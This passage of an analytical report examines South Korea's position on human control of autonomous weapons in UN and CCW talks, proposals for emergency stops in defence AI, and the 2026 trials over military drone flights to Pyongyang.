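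In a *Working Paper* (2024) dated 15 November, while Kim was still minister, South Korea called the expert group in Geneva "the most appropriate forum" for rules on these weapons. It looked forward to the New York meeting as a contribution to the group's work but had reservations, for which it cited an explanation of vote it had delivered jointly with other states. When the consultations opened in May 2025, South Korea spoke for itself and Australia spoke for a group of states, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

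There is a sensible case for Geneva, because the main military powers take part and rules they reject would not cover many of the most advanced weapons. States outside the convention can attend as observers, as the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the New York consultations (Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). But those powers can also block or water down any rule. In its next *Working paper* (2025), South Korea acknowledged a "political impasse" at the convention and regretted that the 2025 annual meeting had shrunk to a single day. It still wanted the talks to stay within the convention, and warned against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion".

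South Korea also answered the Secretary-General's request for views with a 2025 submission that repeats the Blueprint's sentences on responsibility, human involvement and nuclear weapons almost word for word. In it, South Korea warned that operators may rely too heavily on a machine's advice (automation bias). It also argued that "overly risk-centric" discussions could stifle innovation, and that legally binding rules would be "premature" until states agree on what responsible military AI is.

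In that answer, "premature" applies to matters such as surveillance, decision support and logistics. The UN had asked for views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, so the Korean submission excludes those weapons and does not reject a treaty on them.

The submission discusses human involvement but excludes autonomous weapons. The 2024 and 2025 working papers cover autonomous weapons, but they mainly discuss where and how states should negotiate, and neither addresses which decisions a person must make.

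### Looser language in 2026

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit, which produced the *REAIM Pathways to Action* in 2026. *Pathways to Action* states in paragraph 12 that the degree of human involvement depends on the operational context, the task, the technology, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. It also states that software that advises commanders should support their judgement, not replace it. The document has no list of supporters, so it does not show whether South Korea endorsed it.

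Paragraph 12 is more informative than clause 9(e) because it lists what a state should consider. But the factors can support opposite policies. For example, an exhausted soldier supervises a machine poorly, so an army could give the soldier more rest or give the machine more authority.

The Geneva group had to finish its work in 2026. Its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, included a paragraph on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

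At the last session, from 31 August to 4 September, delegates removed many of the safeguards. The news weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared the June draft with the final report and found that these provisions had gone:

- States should be able to predict, trace and explain what a weapon does.
- Nobody may use a weapon if they cannot foresee and limit its effects as the law requires.
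- A weapon in operation may not substantially change its targets or mission limits unless a person makes or approves the change.
- States should limit how many attacks a weapon can carry out by itself.

The third provision would have been especially useful for judging a plan like South Korea's. It would have stopped a machine sent to destroy launchers from adding fuel trucks to its targets on its own, but it would not have required a soldier to approve each shot.

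Delegates also argued over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". The order matters because in the second version "human" no longer describes "control". Pakistan had proposed in 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control means being able to act on that decision by starting, stopping or redirecting the attack. An officer could recognise a mistake but have no way to stop it, or be able to stop an attack without knowing what the weapon was aiming at. Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep "human judgement and control", but 한겨레21 reported that the United States and others got the reference to human control removed.

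The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a United Nations meeting (2026) later that month. The Dutch foreign minister welcomed an agreement among 128 states, The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). South Korea belongs to the convention and did not block the report. In its 2025 paper, it had already described the next step, the convention's review conference, as a chance to "revitalize" the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* lists the conference for 16 to 20 November 2026.

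### Can "appropriate human involvement" include full automation?

Abroad, South Korea promises appropriate human involvement, while its defence plan ends in a third stage called "full automation". The two are compatible if full automation means that machines move and sense by themselves and a person approves every shot. A supply vehicle could drive itself to a trench. An armed vehicle could drive itself to a hill and identify a tank, then wait for a soldier's approval to fire. The army would still need fewer drivers and pilots.

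Some evidence supports this reading. The defence ministry's example of full autonomy is a future system for clearing mines underwater, not one that attacks people. Clause 9(e) of the Blueprint also mentions force separately from other uses of AI, which leaves room for a stricter rule on firing.

A more permissive reading fits the words just as well. Suppose a commander orders drones to destroy any missile launcher in a certain valley before noon. The commander has chosen the type of target, the place and the time, and could call that appropriate human involvement. But nobody checks again before the drones attack, even if a bus has since parked beside a launcher or the software mistakes a crane for one.

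South Korean officials have not said which reading they mean. The defence plan, Kim's published remarks, Cho's speech, the UN submission and the two Geneva papers contain neither a rule that a person must approve each use of force nor a statement that machines may fire by themselves. The objection to the Korean wording is therefore that it would be hard to violate, not that it contradicts the plan.

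Officials have reasons to avoid a fixed rule on human control. A ship's gun may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and requiring human approval for every shot could make it useless. States with different weapons and laws are also more likely to sign a flexible text. But these reasons apply better to an international document than to a national one. The Ministry of National Defense could allow automatic fire against missiles and require approval for attacks on people without waiting for other states to agree.

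Jamming makes the choice more pressing, because an armed vehicle that needs human approval to fire cannot get it once an enemy cuts the radio link. The vehicle can then hold its fire and risk being destroyed, or continue under its last orders. An army that plans to send machines ahead of its soldiers will need a rule for this, and that rule would show how much human involvement Seoul considers appropriate.

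### Kim Myung-joo's case for a way to stop the machine

The head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, Kim Myung-joo, doubts that human approval is enough. At a defence AI seminar in Seoul on 2 September 2026, he argued that people will not be able to intervene in every decision, because sensors deliver more and more data while the time to attack or defend gets shorter. 김 (2026) reported the speech in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "국방 AI, 자율성 커질수록 '멈출 장치' 필요"* (Defence AI needs a means of stopping it as autonomy grows).

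A commander with little time may accept whatever the AI puts on the screen. If one soldier supervises ten vehicles and each needs a decision every two minutes, the soldier has 12 seconds per decision, including the time to work out what the camera is showing. The soldier would formally approve every shot but would rarely have time to find a reason to refuse.

At a minimum, Kim Myung-joo wants people to always be able to stop the AI or reduce its authority. He wants engineers to include, from the start of the design, an emergency stop that works from outside the weapon. He also wants systems to record their inputs and decisions, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and developers to note in advance which uses they have not properly tested. He thinks someone other than the developer and the operator should check that the system is safe.

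An emergency stop is most useful against an error that continues, such as a drone that keeps attacking the wrong kind of vehicle. It is much less useful against the first shot, which may land before anyone reaches for the switch. Requiring a soldier's approval can prevent the first shot, but only if the soldier has time to think. An external switch also needs a working link, so the weapon would have to stop by itself when it lost contact. That would give an enemy a reason to jam the link. These limits are a reason to have both safeguards, with the stop as a backup.

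He called for records, but on the same day in Geneva, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear, and the final report left those terms out.

South Korea could still adopt such requirements at home. Its general AI law, the AI Basic Act, includes an emergency stop function but exempts AI used solely for defence or national security. On the day of the seminar, 오 (2026) reported in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* that the Ministry of National Defense was planning a separate defence AI law. That law would be an obvious place to specify which attacks need a soldier's approval and who must be able to stop them.

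## The Drone Operations Command and the flights over Pyongyang

In October 2024, a month after Kim promised the Seoul summit that military AI would follow ethical standards, South Korean military drones flew over Pyongyang. Two courts have since convicted him of using the flights to provoke North Korea so that Yoon would have grounds to declare martial law. The case concerns whether orders given by people were lawful, and none of the news reports on the judgments attributes to AI any part of the decision to fly the drones.

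### A command for drones

The Drone Operations Command, which flew the drones, was only about a year old. In December 2022, five North Korean drones had crossed the border, and one had reached the edge of the no-fly zone around the presidential office in Seoul. South Korean forces failed to shoot any down, and Yoon ordered the creation of a joint drone unit. The command opened in September 2023 in Pocheon, north of Seoul. Its mission covered reconnaissance, strikes, psychological operations and electromagnetic warfare, and it reported directly to the defence minister.

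Dropping leaflets on an enemy's capital is a psychological operation, so such a flight was formally within the command's mission. The central issue at the trials was why Kim and Yoon wanted it.

The army, navy and air force mainly used their own drones for surveillance, while the Drone Operations Command concentrated on strikes, according to Bahk's *Korea replaces drone command with smaller, specialized headquarters* (2026). The command had its own combat units and a headquarters of about 280 people. Bahk mentions AI only as another technology that reaches the forces too slowly, and doesn't describe any AI in the command's aircraft.

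A small drone can fly a long way without AI. Before take-off, an operator enters a series of map positions, and the autopilot steers from one to the next by satellite navigation. If the drones reached Pyongyang this way, they operated at the second of the four levels on the defence ministry's autonomy scale.

### Accusation, denial and silence

On 11 October 2024, North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang on 3, 9 and 10 October to drop propaganda leaflets. Kim Yong-hyun responded with a "vague denial" (Kim Tong-hyung, *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights*, Associated Press, 2026). His ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the accusation.

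On 19 October, North Korean state media published photographs of a crashed drone and identified it as a type South Korea had displayed on Armed Forces Day, 1 October. South Korea's defence ministry still would not confirm the flights. Tension rose sharply that month, but the two sides did not fight.

The ministry's silence left lawmakers without an answer about who had approved the flights and why. It was not evidence of a crime, since governments often refuse to discuss even lawful covert operations.

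### From the minister to the operators

The Seoul Central District Court found that Kim had planned and led the operation and that Yoon had approved it from the start, according to *내란특검, '평양 무인기 尹' 2심도 징역 30년 구형* (Special prosecutors again seek 30 years for Yoon; 최, 2026). Two officers were also defendants. Yeo In-hyung headed the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military's internal security agency, and took part in discussions about creating conditions for martial law. Kim Yong-dae headed the Drone Operations Command and directed the flights.

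Investigators found some of their main evidence on Yeo's phone. In a memo, Yeo wrote of the need to attack a target that would force the North to respond, and listed Pyongyang and the North's nuclear facilities. He also noted ways to sustain a low-intensity drone conflict between the two Koreas. Because Yeo wrote the memo, it is strong evidence that at least one defendant was thinking about provocation, but weaker evidence of what Yoon intended.

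The special prosecutors charged the drone commander with obstructing official duties by deception and with getting others to write false official documents. Unlike the others, he did not face a charge of benefiting the enemy, because the prosecutors doubted that he shared the aim of preparing for martial law. They later argued that he had used his subordinates to conceal the operation.

Press accounts of the judgment do not trace the order below the commander, and none of the four defendants was an operator. The abuse-of-power charge against Yoon, Kim and Yeo was that ordering the operation made military personnel do things they had no duty to do. Under that charge, the crime was committed against the people who carried out the flights.

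An operator could have checked the aircraft, its load and its route, but could not have told from them whether the flight was meant to retaliate for the balloons or to provoke a crisis. Requiring human approval for each flight would therefore not have prevented this operation. People had approved it at every level the court described, and the two at the top knew its purpose.

### The judgment of 12 June 2026

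Prosecutors had indicted Yoon, Kim and Yeo in November 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The sentences at the two trials were as follows.

| Defendant | District court, 12 June 2026 | Sought by prosecutors on appeal | High court, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | 30 years | 30 years | 23 years |
| Kim Yong-hyun | 30 years | 30 years | 23 years |
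| Yeo In-hyung | 15 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| Kim Yong-dae | 3 years, suspended for 5 | 5 years | 2 years 6 months, suspended for 4 |

At the first trial, prosecutors asked for only 25 years for Kim, but the district court gave him the same sentence as Yoon. This sentence is separate from his 30 years for the insurrection.

The district court convicted Yoon of abuse of power and "benefiting the enemy". The second offence also covers harming South Korea's own military interests, so a conviction did not require the defendants to be working for North Korea or to want it to gain anything.

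According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case* (2026), the court found that the defendants had used psychological warfare to draw a reaction from North Korea, hoping for an armed provocation, such as a local clash, or at least enough tension to create a national security crisis. The judges called this a betrayal of the public's expectation that a president and defence minister would use force only for legitimate purposes.

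The court considered the flights harmful because they had exposed South Korean military assets and led the North to strengthen its readiness. The special prosecutors had also argued that a crashed drone revealed classified information about operations and equipment. An enemy that recovers a drone can examine its parts and perhaps work out where it came from and how to detect later ones.

But any reconnaissance flight risks the same loss, and armed forces accept that risk when they expect to gain useful intelligence. The exposure looked much worse here because the court found no legitimate military purpose for the flights.

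### The balloon defence

North Korea had flown thousands of balloons carrying rubbish into the South earlier in 2024. Yoon's lawyers argued that the drones were "a legitimate act of self-defense" in response to those balloons and had nothing to do with martial law, according to Vaid's *South Korea's Yoon gets 30 years for sending drones north* (2026). They also argued that Yoon had neither ordered the flights nor approved them afterwards.

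A defendant can argue both that an operation was lawful and that someone else was responsible for it, but here the first argument weakens the second. If the flights were a justified act of national self-defence against a nuclear-armed neighbour, one would expect the president to have approved them.

The court rejected the balloon explanation partly because of timing. 이 (2026) reported in *‘평양 무인기 작전’ 윤석열, 2심서 징역 23년으로 감형* (Yoon's sentence cut to 23 years on appeal) that, according to the judges, Kim had carried out the operation during a period when the North was not launching balloons. Timing alone would not be enough to reject the explanation, because a government may take weeks to plan its retaliation or may want to deter the next launch. It is stronger evidence when combined with Yeo's memo about finding a target that the North would have to respond to.

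Yoon's martial law address of 3 December is harder to interpret, because it fits a failed plan to provoke the North about as well as it fits the defence's account. He called opposition lawmakers North Korea-sympathising "anti-state" forces, but most of his complaints were about their impeachments of officials and their cuts to his budget. The defence could argue that a president who had risked a war for a pretext might be expected to use it. But the North had not attacked by then, so he had no clash to cite.

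According to Kim Tong-hyung, the lawyers also warned that a guilty verdict would itself damage national security. Future commanders might hesitate over covert missions if judges could examine their motives years later. That is a real drawback, but if courts could never consider the purpose of a military operation, a minister could make almost any use of force lawful by calling it retaliation.

### The appeal

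On 4 December 2026, the Seoul High Court upheld the finding that Yoon, Kim and Yeo had committed the crime together, but reduced all four sentences. *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다* (Yoon gets 23 years on appeal, seven fewer) (박, 2026) gives the fullest account of the court's reasons.

The district court had treated benefiting the enemy and abuse of power as separate offences. The high court ruled that they were a single act that broke two laws, and in such cases a Korean court sets the punishment by the more serious offence.

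The other concerned harm. The high court held that the offence requires actual harm to the country's military interests and that the danger of a clash did not count, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The judges also found too little proof that the defendants had meant to leak secrets such as the drones' flight paths.

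The judges found that the operation damaged military interests in various ways, according to the Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* (2026), a Reuters report. 박's headline includes the words "no harm to military interests", which goes too far, since the court could not have upheld the conviction without finding some harm. The reports do not make clear which kinds of damage were enough for the conviction.

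The high court found that Yoon had approved the operation to create the conditions for martial law, believing he could use his authority as commander-in-chief "for political gains". It called the plan to trigger a provocation "highly reprehensible". The court left the legality of martial law itself to the insurrection trial. In setting Yoon's sentence, it also took into account a finalised seven-year sentence he had received in another case.

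The governing Democratic Party objected that the absence of a clash was luck and no credit to Yoon, 곽 (2026) reported in *윤석열 '무인기 사태' 7년 감형에…민주당 "대단히 유감* (Democratic Party "deeply regrets" the seven-year cut). The party has a point about blame, because the defendants took the same risk whether or not the North fired back. But when an offence is defined by harm, judges cannot count a war that never happened as damage, however reckless the plan was. They can consider the recklessness in sentencing, and 23 years is still a very long sentence. The People Power Party, Yoon's party during his presidency, made no official comment.

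On the day of the ruling, neither Yoon nor the special prosecutors had confirmed whether they would appeal to the Supreme Court. The high court is due to rule in January 2027 on Yoon's appeal against his life sentence for insurrection.

### The end of the command

The defence ministry replaced the Drone Operations Command with a Defense Drone Headquarters on 1 November 2026. It had announced the reorganisation on 26 June, two weeks after the district court's judgment. The new body plans what drones the forces need, tests technology and helps to buy equipment, but does not command combat operations.

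Officials gave military reasons for the overhaul. They told Bahk for *Korea overhauls UAV command structure, plans drone training for all soldiers* (2026) that dedicated drone units in Ukraine had gradually become part of ordinary divisions, brigades and battalions. They also said each service needed different drones and should develop its own ways of using them. In November an official added that drone strikes worked less well when a separate command ran them apart from artillery and aircraft. None of the reasons Bahk quotes refers to the Pyongyang flights, although the court case probably hurt the command's chances of survival.

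The headquarters' staff fell from about 280 to 100, though an official said in June that its mission was "changing, not shrinking." Officers ranked major or above rose from 17% of staff to more than half, so their number stayed at roughly 50 and nearly all the cuts fell on more junior staff. The last head of the old command stayed on to become the new headquarters' first head.

The command's units and aircraft are going to the army, air force and marines. Each service will carry out both reconnaissance and strikes, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff will fit these into wider operations. More officers may therefore see an unusual order before anyone launches a drone. That could make a secret operation harder to arrange, but it won't help them tell whether a minister has given the real reason for an order.

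The Ministry of National Defense also wants far more drones for the forces, with a target of 20,000 by 2030. They would include cheap reconnaissance aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target. The ministry plans to train all 500,000 service members to fly drones, with about 60,000 training aircraft by 2029, or roughly one per squad.

To buy drones faster, the ministry wants a separate law and a purchasing system modelled on Blue UAS, the US programme that vets commercial drones for military use. An official told Bahk that the forces should field equipment first and keep upgrading it as they learn from using it, because drone technology changes within weeks. That makes sense for a cheap camera drone, since a failure may lose little more than the aircraft. For a loitering munition, the ministry would need to decide which faults it can safely leave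 for soldiers to discover.
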